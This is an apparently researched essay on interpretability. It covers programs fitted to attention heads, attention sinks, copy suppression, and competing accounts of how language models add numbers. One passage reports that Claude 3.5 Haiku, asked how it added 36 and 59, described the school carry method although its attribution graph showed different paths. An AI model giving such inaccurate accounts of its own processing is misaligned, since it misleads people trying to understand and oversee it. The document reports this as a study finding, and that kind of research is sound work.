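```
IoU = sum of min(real, predicted) / sum of max(real, predicted)
```

Suppose a token gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two earlier tokens, and the program predicts 1 and 0. Comparing the actual and predicted weight for each earlier token, the smaller values are 0.7 and 0, and the larger ones are 1 and 0.3. The score is therefore 0.7/1.3 = 0.54, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

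Each row of both patterns adds up to 1, so a program that places a share m of the attention correctly scores m/(2 − m). A program that places 70% correctly therefore scores only 0.54. The last column of the table uses this formula to convert the average scores back into approximate shares.

| Model | Attention heads | Mean score of the best program | Attention in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
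| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.69 | about 82% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 0.74 | about 85% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | 0.79 | about 88% |

BERT's heads were much harder to fit. For the other three models, Hayes and colleagues report that fit improves with model size, and they suggest that heads in larger models have narrower functions, which are easier to write as programs. But the paper's numbers are inconsistent. An appendix gives lower means, 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama, and describes the scores for Llama-3B as moderate compared with the close matches in GPT-2. Scores also vary a lot between heads, and a substantial fraction of heads score below 0.40.

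A head's "best program" is the one that scores highest on it among all the programs Claude wrote for any head in the model. For 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% of those in TinyLlama, it was written for a different head. Switching to the best program raised the mean score by 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.39 in TinyLlama. By the appendix's figures, then, the program Claude wrote for a particular head scored only about 0.46 on average in GPT-2 and 0.28 in TinyLlama.

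So Claude was not very good at working out what a head does from examples of its attention. It was better at producing a varied collection of programs, from which a search could pick one that fits. That is a legitimate way to find a hypothesis if the program is then tested on new text. It also has the advantage that heads can share programs. Hayes and colleagues describe Llama-3B as dominated by a narrow set of recurring programs, and an account of its 672 heads is much shorter if many share the same code. But heads can also share a program because it is generic and fits all of them loosely.

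### Replacing the heads

Hayes and colleagues start with the heads whose programs score highest and work down in order of score.

They measured the damage with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each prediction. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity on TinyStories rose by as little as 16%, which means the correct next token got about 14% less probability on a geometric average. They also tried two other replacements, in the same order.

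| What replaces the head's pattern or output | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|
| Its best program | As little as 16% higher with a quarter of the heads replaced |
| Nothing (the head's output becomes zero) | Worse than the programs at every level in GPT-2 and Llama-3B; no different in TinyLlama up to about a quarter of the heads |
| A program from a different category | More than 1,000% higher after 5–10% of the heads |

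A program from the wrong category does so much damage partly because it can make a head that normally contributes little add a lot of unrelated information to the residual stream. This is worse than removing the head. The comparison shows that a head's pattern matters, but even a very rough program could do better than one from the wrong category.

Comparing programs with deletion is more informative. In TinyLlama, the first quarter of the programs did no better than deleting the heads. Hayes and colleagues think that the highest-scoring heads in that model are mostly ones that can be removed with little effect, and that the programs start to help only after those. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did better than deletion from the start.

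They also tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday physical situations, social situations, and cause and effect. Accuracy did not drop significantly until programs had replaced 30–40% of the heads. But deleting the same heads gave nearly the same accuracy until roughly half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. So at 30–40%, accuracy on these questions barely distinguishes GPT-2 with programs from GPT-2 with those heads missing. Some models scored slightly higher with a few heads replaced, which the researchers say may be a pruning effect.

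### Heads that attend to the first token

Attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head has to attend to something even when nothing in the text is relevant. In trained models, this attention usually goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. If the value vector at that token is close to zero, so is the head's output.

Inactive heads are common. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, studied 14 language models, including the 3-billion-parameter Llama. On average they could zero more than 12% of the heads, chosen separately for each input, and keep accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, within 1 percentage point of the original. The size of a head's output was a better guide to whether it was inactive than its attention to the first token.

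A program that sends all attention to the first token fits these heads well and gets a high IoU, even if they sometimes do something useful. Suppose a head attends to the first token from nine positions out of ten, and from the tenth it attends to an earlier copy of the current word. The first-token program gets 90% of the attention right and scores 0.9/1.1 = 0.82, above the average for Llama-3B, but it misses the only useful thing the head does. Hayes and colleagues warn that many of the Llama heads attend mainly to the first token and occasionally do something else.

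The programs are compared with three baselines: attention to a random token for each row, attention to one random column, and equal attention to all available tokens. These omit the obvious trivial program, which always attends to the first token, so they don't measure how much of the score comes from attending to that token. That program would play the same role as a rule that scores well on verbal explanations without using their content.

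Deleting a head that attends mostly to the first token can hurt a model's performance, even when the head's attention pattern looks empty. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed the heads that attend most to the first token, then measured average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy | Perplexity |
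|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.7 → 20.6 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing attention heads with programs nearly tripled perplexity, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about four points. Multiple-choice accuracy can therefore change little even when a program replaces a head poorly, so the perplexity results deserve more weight.

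The table suggests another reason why programs beat deletion in Hayes and colleagues' experiments. A first-token head may add nearly the same vector to the residual stream at every position, and later layers may depend on that vector. A first-token program keeps it while deletion removes it, so the program would then have an advantage even if it contained no information about the text. A fairer baseline would replace each head's output with its average, which also keeps a constant contribution.

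The result could also depend on the text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite an earlier study of three heads in Llama-2-7B, which found that the harm from removing a head could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or from GitHub, a site for computer code. A head that is inactive on TinyStories might therefore matter in a Python file. The question-answering tests go beyond simple stories, but they contain only multiple-choice questions, and removing inactive heads hardly changes scores on that kind of test.

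Still, some of the programs must capture part of what the heads do. In TinyLlama, replacing heads with programs works better than deleting them once the easiest quarter of heads has been removed. The attention sinks should start to run out around that point. Replacing every head with the first-token pattern, in the same order, would show how much of the advantage comes from the more specific programs.

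### What the programs leave out

When a program replaces a head's attention pattern, the head still uses its own value vectors. Replacing the patterns of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small would therefore make only the query and key matrices unnecessary, and these hold about 11% of the model's weights.

The programs also skip the steps by which the model arrives at a pattern. A real head works from the residual stream, which contains the results of earlier layers, while a program works from the text. A program for an induction head could find earlier copies of the current token directly, without the previous-token head that the model uses. Even if its pattern were right at every position, it would not explain how the model produces that pattern. Working from the text makes the programs easy to run and test, but they are closer to predictions of behaviour than to the decompiled programs of small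 transformers, where each line corresponds to a part of the network.

### Rules for a head's output

Friedman and colleagues cover some of what these programs omit. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each attention head's output in GPT-2 small. This produced up to 2,048 features per head, and they tried to explain when each feature turns on. Another autoencoder supplied the input features, which in the first layer mostly correspond to single tokens.

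Whether an output feature turns on depends on two kinds of scores, which the researchers compute from the weights. An attention score measures how strongly a feature at the current position makes the head attend to a feature at an earlier position. A value score measures how much the earlier feature raises or lowers the output feature when the head attends to it.

A skip-gram rule needs both scores to be positive. One feature in the first layer responds to "then" if "If" came earlier in the text, and the rule is

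```
If ... then  →  feature on
```

The dots can stand for any number of tokens. In the paper's made-up illustration, a Canadian city followed later by "speaks" promotes "English".

An absence rule covers exceptions, such as that "speaks" shouldn't lead to "English" if the city is Montreal. In GPT-2, one feature turns on at "com" when "://" came earlier, as in a web address, unless "twitter" also occurs. The value score of "twitter" is only slightly negative (−0.007, against +0.119 for "://"), so it lowers the feature mainly by taking attention away from "://".

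A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose "://" has an attention score of 3 and ten other tokens each have a score of 0. After the softmax, "://" gets 67% of the attention. Adding "twitter" with a score of 4 cuts that to 24%. If we count "://" as worth 1 and "twitter" as worth −0.06, which is their ratio in the real feature, the feature's value falls from 0.67 to about 0.20.

Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. One feature in the first layer responds more strongly when "games" appears several times. A head can count the way the decompiled program for nested brackets does, by giving part of its attention to a start marker. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples and didn't measure how common such rules are.

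### How well the rules fit

The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, so there are about 600 million possible pairs. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 earlier features with the highest value scores, and for each of those, the 100 current features with the highest attention scores. They then ranked these 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the scores or by estimating from some text how much each pair matters. The rules predict that the output feature is on if at least one of its chosen pairs is present.

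The researchers tested 100 features from each head. The figure of about 100 rules for most features comes from this test and counts only skip-gram rules. The rules fitted less well in higher layers, and the researchers suggest that the input features may be the cause. Features in later layers also depend on all the computation before them, including MLPs, so a rule such as "feature 412 followed by feature 9,031" is no clearer than the features it mentions.

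Hayes and colleagues found the opposite trend in the same model, with heads in earlier layers generally harder to fit than those in later ones. The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. It may be easy to predict which tokens a late head attends to but hard to predict what information it takes from them.

The test also made it easy for skip-gram rules to score well. Friedman and colleagues tested rules on the texts that activated a feature most strongly and on random texts in which it was off. For the web-address feature, the strongest examples won't contain "twitter", and few random texts contain a web address at all. A rule that omits the "twitter" exception would therefore score almost perfectly. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of test favours rules that catch every example over rules that avoid false alarms. OpenAI's scores for verbal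 explanations of neurons had the same weakness.

Exceptions are common. The paper reports that over a fourth of first-layer features have an absence rule in one place and over a third in another, and that a majority of features across the whole model have one. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that match a skip-gram rule also contain a feature that suppresses it. To check that these features suppress the output, the researchers added the distracting word one to four times at the beginning of texts, and the output feature's activation fell further with each copy. They ran this experiment only in the first layer.

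Their search also assumes that the same earlier feature attracts the attention and provides the information. This assumption fails for a head that attends to the previous token, whatever it is, because its attention depends on position but the information it passes on depends on the token. The first line of the copying program works this way, so a list of skip-gram rules describes it clumsily.

At 100 rules per feature, describing every feature of all 144 heads would take about 29 million rules, roughly one for every four weights in the model. Unlike the Python programs, these rules have not been put back into GPT-2 to see whether it still predicts text. The tests only compare predicted activations with real ones, counting each feature as on or off.

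### Copy suppression

The most thorough account of a single head in this literature is older and was largely done by hand. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (both counted from 0) and concluded that, across ordinary web text, it mainly stops the model from repeating words too readily.

Their example is "All's fair in love and". The earlier layers have seen "love" and predict it again. The head notices this prediction, attends back to "love", and lowers its score, which makes the correct word "war" more likely. In loose RASP:

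```
guess = tokens that earlier layers predict at this position
found = select(tokens, guess, in)
logits of the tokens found  →  lower
```

McDougall and colleagues first checked the idea against the weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token put it among the ten tokens whose scores fell most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, predicting a token drew more attention to that token than to any other. Both tests cover the whole vocabulary, so they don't depend on a choice of sentences.

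They then removed everything from the head except this mechanism. At each position they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers the token's own score. They replaced the rest with its average. On web text, this reduced version preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions, and 88.1% where the head mattered most. Replacing the head's direct effect with its average would score 0%, so a constant contribution can't explain these results, though it might explain a first-token program's score.

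It is still not a complete program for the head, because the head's own weights determine how much attention each remaining token gets. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain precisely when the suppression happens or how strong it is. Hayes and colleagues' code does predict the amount of attention, but it relies on the network to compute the effect of that attention.

Copy suppression is also hard to capture in a program whose only input is text. To predict this head's attention, a Python function would have to determine which earlier words the model is about to repeat, which would require something close to a language model. A three-line description is possible only because one of its variables is the model's own prediction halfway through the computation. Programs for later heads may generally need such variables.

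McDougall and colleagues worked out the copy-suppression mechanism only in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 Medium, one of their weight tests picked out two of the three heads that most reduce the model's preference for the correct name in the indirect-object task. They found weaker signs of copy suppression in the Pythia models.

The account explains why some heads in GPT-2 small make the correct answer less likely on that task. When the answer is "Mary", other heads have already copied "Mary" into the prediction, and a head that suppresses copied words will suppress a correct one too. If researchers remove the heads that copy the name, the suppressing heads have less to suppress and stop making the answer less likely. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this effect accounts for 39% of the model's recovery after the removal.

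That recovery complicates the comparison between programs and deletion, because deleting a head can do little harm either when the head was idle or when later heads make up for the loss. Hayes and colleagues attribute the TinyLlama result to idle heads. This is plausible, since many heads attend to the first token, but their experiment doesn't rule out compensation. Measuring each head's direct effect on the output before deleting it would help separate the two explanations.

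## Language-model behaviours with no single short program

People learn a short, correct program for addition at school: add the last digits, carry the one if there is one, then add the next digits. Language models can add small numbers, so researchers can check whether they run that program or some other short one. Three groups have checked, mostly in different models, and each described a different procedure, none of which includes a carry.

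### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They used numbers that each model reads and writes as a single token, so the model has to produce the whole answer in one step. To find which parts of the model matter for arithmetic, they ran a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", replaced the output of one attention head or MLP with its output on an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38.

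Very few attention heads mattered. In the smaller Llama, six were enough for addition, and three of these do the same simple job in all four operations. Each copies one token to the end of the prompt. In loose RASP:

```
a      = the first number
op     = the operator
b      = the second number
answer = f(a, op, b)
```

The program is short because it leaves the arithmetic inside `f`. In the model, the MLPs in the upper half of the network compute `f`. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answer from the hidden state succeeded only at the last token and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

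They then patched individual neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep the arithmetic mostly intact when averages replaced the rest. To see what a neuron does, they plotted its activation for every pair of numbers and looked for patterns.

| Type of heuristic | When such a neuron responds |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
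| Digit pattern | The tens digit of the result is 6 |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same |
| Several results (division only) | The answer is one of a few unrelated numbers, such as 4, 5 or 7 |

For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose other neurons raise the scores of numbers ending in 8 and of numbers with a 5 in the tens place, and that each rule adds one point.

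| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 157 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 258 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

No single neuron picks out 158. That number scores highest because the rules overlap there, and if the tens-digit neurons responded weakly, 168 would score almost as high.

The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. A match required 60% overlap between the prompts the rule covers and the prompts where the neuron has the most effect. Some matches could be due to chance, because there are many rules to try, including 83 versions of the remainder rules for each number. There is no ground truth for what a neuron does, so the researchers chose the 60% threshold by judging false matches by eye.

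Removing neurons gives stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons of one type cut accuracy on the sums covered by that type's rule by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and cut accuracy on other sums by less. Removing the neurons whose rules apply to a particular sum lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of other heuristic neurons. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

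The whole circuit's faithfulness of 0.96 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure compares the score of the right answer with the highest score of any token. If the right answer is 158 and the circuit scores 168 slightly higher, faithfulness can still be close to 1 even though the circuit gives the wrong answer.

The account also predicts mistakes poorly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, and the neurons' total contribution towards the right answer was only slightly weaker.

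The heuristics do not seem to be a stage that models pass through on the way to a proper algorithm. Small networks sometimes memorize their training data and, much later, switch abruptly to a simpler, general solution, which researchers call grokking. Saved copies of Pythia from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000 instead showed a gradual build-up of the same heuristics. These already accounted for most of its arithmetic performance in the early copies.

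### Numbers on a helix

A neuron that responds when the result is between 150 and 180 needs some signal for the approximate result, and the list of heuristics does not explain where that signal comes from. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first examined how models store numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

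They found that a number's hidden state lies close to a helix. One part grows in a straight line with the number, and other parts go round in circles, completing a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers:

```
helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)]   for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100
```

C is a matrix that they fitted to the hidden states. A model with numbers in this form could add by adding angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59:

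| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The straight-line part has to separate 95 from 195. The other rows still matter because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the last row's circle, so a small error there would give 94 or 96. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles for accuracy, much as people use decimal digits.

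To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's hidden state with the helix's value for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the right answer's logit. For comparison, they also inserted the right number's real hidden state, and a version of that state compressed by a standard statistical method to as many dimensions as the helix has.

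| Task | Real hidden state | Standard compression | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix beat the compression on addition and subtraction but lost on the other three tasks, so it probably misses some of the numbers' structure. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, which is some evidence that a helix isn't flexible enough to match anything.

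In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Adding angles requires multiplying, since cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 do something like this, but could not isolate the computation. They have good evidence for the program's variables but can only guess at the line that does the addition.

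### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable substitute for its MLPs, with 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph showing how these features influenced one another in producing the output. The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, which applied it to simple behaviours of an 18-layer model.

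The graph for "36+59=" has two main paths. One is approximate, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 that lead to "the sum is near 92". The other handles last digits, and a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". As a program:

```
rough  = about(a) + about(b)          (near 92)
last   = TABLE[a % 10, b % 10]        (6 and 9 give 5)
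answer = the number near rough that ends in last
```

This program is short, even with the table. The 6-and-9 feature also responds to 9 and 6, so 55 entries would cover every pair of digits. But the graph shows only one sum, and Lindsey and colleagues call their simplified diagrams highly distilled and subjective.

The researchers found that the model uses the table entry elsewhere. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the same feature helps the model predict the year 1995, because 36 ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding, 1959, ends in 9. When they replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

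Asking a model how it got an answer is not a reliable way to find the program it used. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method, including carrying the 1, but the graph for that prompt contained the same two paths as before.

### Where the accounts conflict

Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. A neuron that follows the period-10 angle of a sum responds to every sum that ends in a particular digit. Nikankin and colleagues would label it a digit pattern, Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the helix, and both could be right.

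Other neurons are harder to reconcile with a helix. Nikankin and colleagues show one in Llama 3 8B that responds to subtractions whose result is a multiple of 8 and promotes numbers such as 192, 384 and 288. A helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 gives no reason to expect this. They think findings about circular number features describe only part of a larger mixture. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the clock may be one method among several, and they found weaker evidence for it in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models.

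Anthropic's account differs from the clock on the last digit, where it has a memorized table instead of a rotation. The tool may have caused this difference, because its substitute for the MLPs describes everything with features that are mostly off and so might split a smooth rotation into separate pieces, one of which looks like "6 plus 9". Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied the method to how GPT-2 compares numbers and largely confirmed that it finds real structure, but also found hints that such substitutes may break up a computation differently.

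The tests also differ in ways that affect the answer. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums right for Kantamneni and Tegmark, who used numbers up to 99 and included instructions in the prompt. It got 23% right for Nikankin and colleagues, who used numbers up to 300 and bare prompts. Models that split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma 2, must need a further procedure to combine the digits. In four-digit problems, a 2026 search for a carry variable mostly failed, as described earlier. It is therefore unlikely that one program describes how language models add. To decide between the programs for a single model, researchers could substitute each for the same MLPs on the same sums and see which reproduces the model's mistakes.

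### What attribution graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they add that this is hard to quantify precisely. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and they say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the figure is not the share of the model that researchers understand. The model's behaviour on the other three-quarters of the prompts may still have compact programs that the tool missed.

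The substitute never reproduces the MLPs exactly, so each graph contains uninterpretable error nodes that stand for the difference. The researchers also prune weak connections and group similar features by hand. Some indirect connections in a graph may not exist in the real model, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to experiments that change the model's final output.

The most serious gap for program-level hypotheses is that the graphs take the model's attention patterns as given and do not explain them. In RASP terms, they leave out every `select`. A graph of the copying program would show that a token moved from one position to another, but not the rule for choosing the position to copy from, which is most of the algorithm.

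*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces why each attention head attends where it does, without using a substitute model. It traces a separate circuit for each prompt in the indirect-object task. In three language models, it finds no single circuit for the task. The circuits vary systematically with sentence structure and fall into a small number of groups. This is evidence against a one-rule program, but a program with a few cases might still be fairly short.

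Even when a graph contains a clear program, other mechanisms run beside it. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and also a shortcut that skips Texas. In one of the medical examples, Lindsey and colleagues found many heuristics working in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a review of such work by two philosophers, concludes that compact circuits and shallow heuristics coexist in the same model.

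### The complex-systems objection

These findings fit an argument Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made in 2025, that large models resemble complex systems, which are hard to describe compactly. If a behaviour comes from thousands of weak influences, no small subset of them is the mechanism, and a short account has to leave out some that matter.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, based on research on how people use explanations. They contrast a language model with a clinic's scoring rule. The rule gives one point for an abnormal heart trace, one for a raised blood marker and half a point for age over 65, and subtracts one if there is a clear non-cardiac cause. A patient with two points or more sees a specialist the same day. Staff can change one entry and know exactly what will happen. Pafla and colleagues argue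 that a language model has no such small set of factors, so researchers build simplified stand-ins and may mistake their own concepts for the model's. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their work, because they defined the types of heuristic themselves.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted less ambitious goals in late 2025. The change is informative about what experienced researchers expect to be useful, but it is weak evidence about whether compact programs exist.

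The objection is strongest against programs for whole models, where few people dispute it. Even Huang and colleagues, who designed D-RASP, hope for short programs only for individual tasks, not for a whole language model with all its stored facts. They also don't expect a short program where a model relies on heuristics that fail on longer inputs, so language-model arithmetic may be a poor candidate. Their small transformers did not learn a method of binary addition that works for numbers of any length, and problems with one-token answers don't test whether a language model has learned one.

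The objection does not hold for every behaviour. A short program approximately describes induction heads. For arithmetic, a few lines of code describe the attention half of the circuit, and only the MLP half is hard to describe.

### Accuracy per line

A bag of heuristics is still a program, only a longer one, but so are a network's own weights. It is therefore more useful to ask how much accuracy each extra line adds.

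For addition in Llama 3 8B, the bag of heuristics has 3,200 neurons. If each neuron counts as one line, the bag is about 28 times shorter than a table of all 90,601 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300. This is real compression, although the count ignores the strength of each neuron's effect. Nikankin and colleagues tested the bag by removing neurons, which is a weaker test than replacing the neurons with the rules.

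Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, about 1%, were enough to get 80% of their prompts right. They fitted a formula to the input of each of these neurons and ran the formulas as a substitute for the actual inputs. The published formula has 27 fitted numbers per neuron.

| Description of two-digit addition in GPT-J | Size | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| `a + b` | One line | The 80.5% of answers that are correct |
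| A table of the model's answers | 10,000 entries | Every answer |
| The neuron formulas | About 124,000 numbers | Roughly three-quarters of the real neurons' performance |

The formulas predict answers worse than the table does and far worse than `a + b` does. They are useful because they describe something inside the network. Accuracy per line is therefore misleading if accuracy means agreement with the model's outputs, because the correct one-line program will nearly always score highest on a task that the model does well. A better score would count only the inputs where the model and `a + b` disagree, or measure how well each line predicts an internal variable.

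The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. If cosines are a basic operation, the clock takes a few lines, but in a language with only ranges and remainders, the same computation needs many rules. Some of the 3,200 neurons may look like separate heuristics because the researchers' list of types did not include rotations.

Evidence from ordinary text is more encouraging about how quickly accuracy grows. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the part of a network of each size that best approximates the full model's output. They found that a small part, mostly from early layers, can reconstruct the top of the output distribution, meaning the most likely tokens. This suggests a short description could capture much of the model's behaviour. But they measured size in components, and a single MLP can take thousands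 of lines to describe. The best components could also differ from one text to the next, as the circuits for the indirect-object task do.

### Predicting failures and guiding edits

Another reply is that a partial program can be useful even if it leaves most of the model unexplained. Outside arithmetic, there is decent evidence that such programs can predict failures. C-RASP correctly predicted which copying and retrieval tasks a fine-tuned GPT-2 would fail on longer inputs, without describing the model's internals. A small circuit from a weight-sparse model correctly predicted mistakes on long nested lists. In both cases the program was simple enough to show which inputs would cause failures.

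The arithmetic accounts have done less well. To justify its length, a bag of 3,200 rules should predict which sums Llama will get wrong. The number of applicable rules had the opposite relationship to errors from the one expected, and the average strength of the rules differed only slightly between right and wrong answers. Running Llama on every sum would be a better way to find its errors, but this becomes impossible for longer numbers, where a good program would be most valuable.

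Partial programs have worked better as guides to edits. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". In a medical example, the model had suggested asking a pregnant patient about visual disturbances. After they suppressed its features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, it suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder problems, for which it also had active features. The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before they measured the effects.

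These edits worked in a commercial model even though most of its computation was unexplained, which is good evidence that the variables in the graphs are real. It is weaker evidence for the complete programs, because an edit can succeed even if the model also reaches its answer by other routes. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state required a stronger edit, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such places fit less naturally into the mechanism. A program with a variable called `state` would not have predicted how strong the edit had to be. The examples also come from the successful quarter of prompts, so they do not show how often a researcher could make a useful edit to a behaviour chosen in advance.
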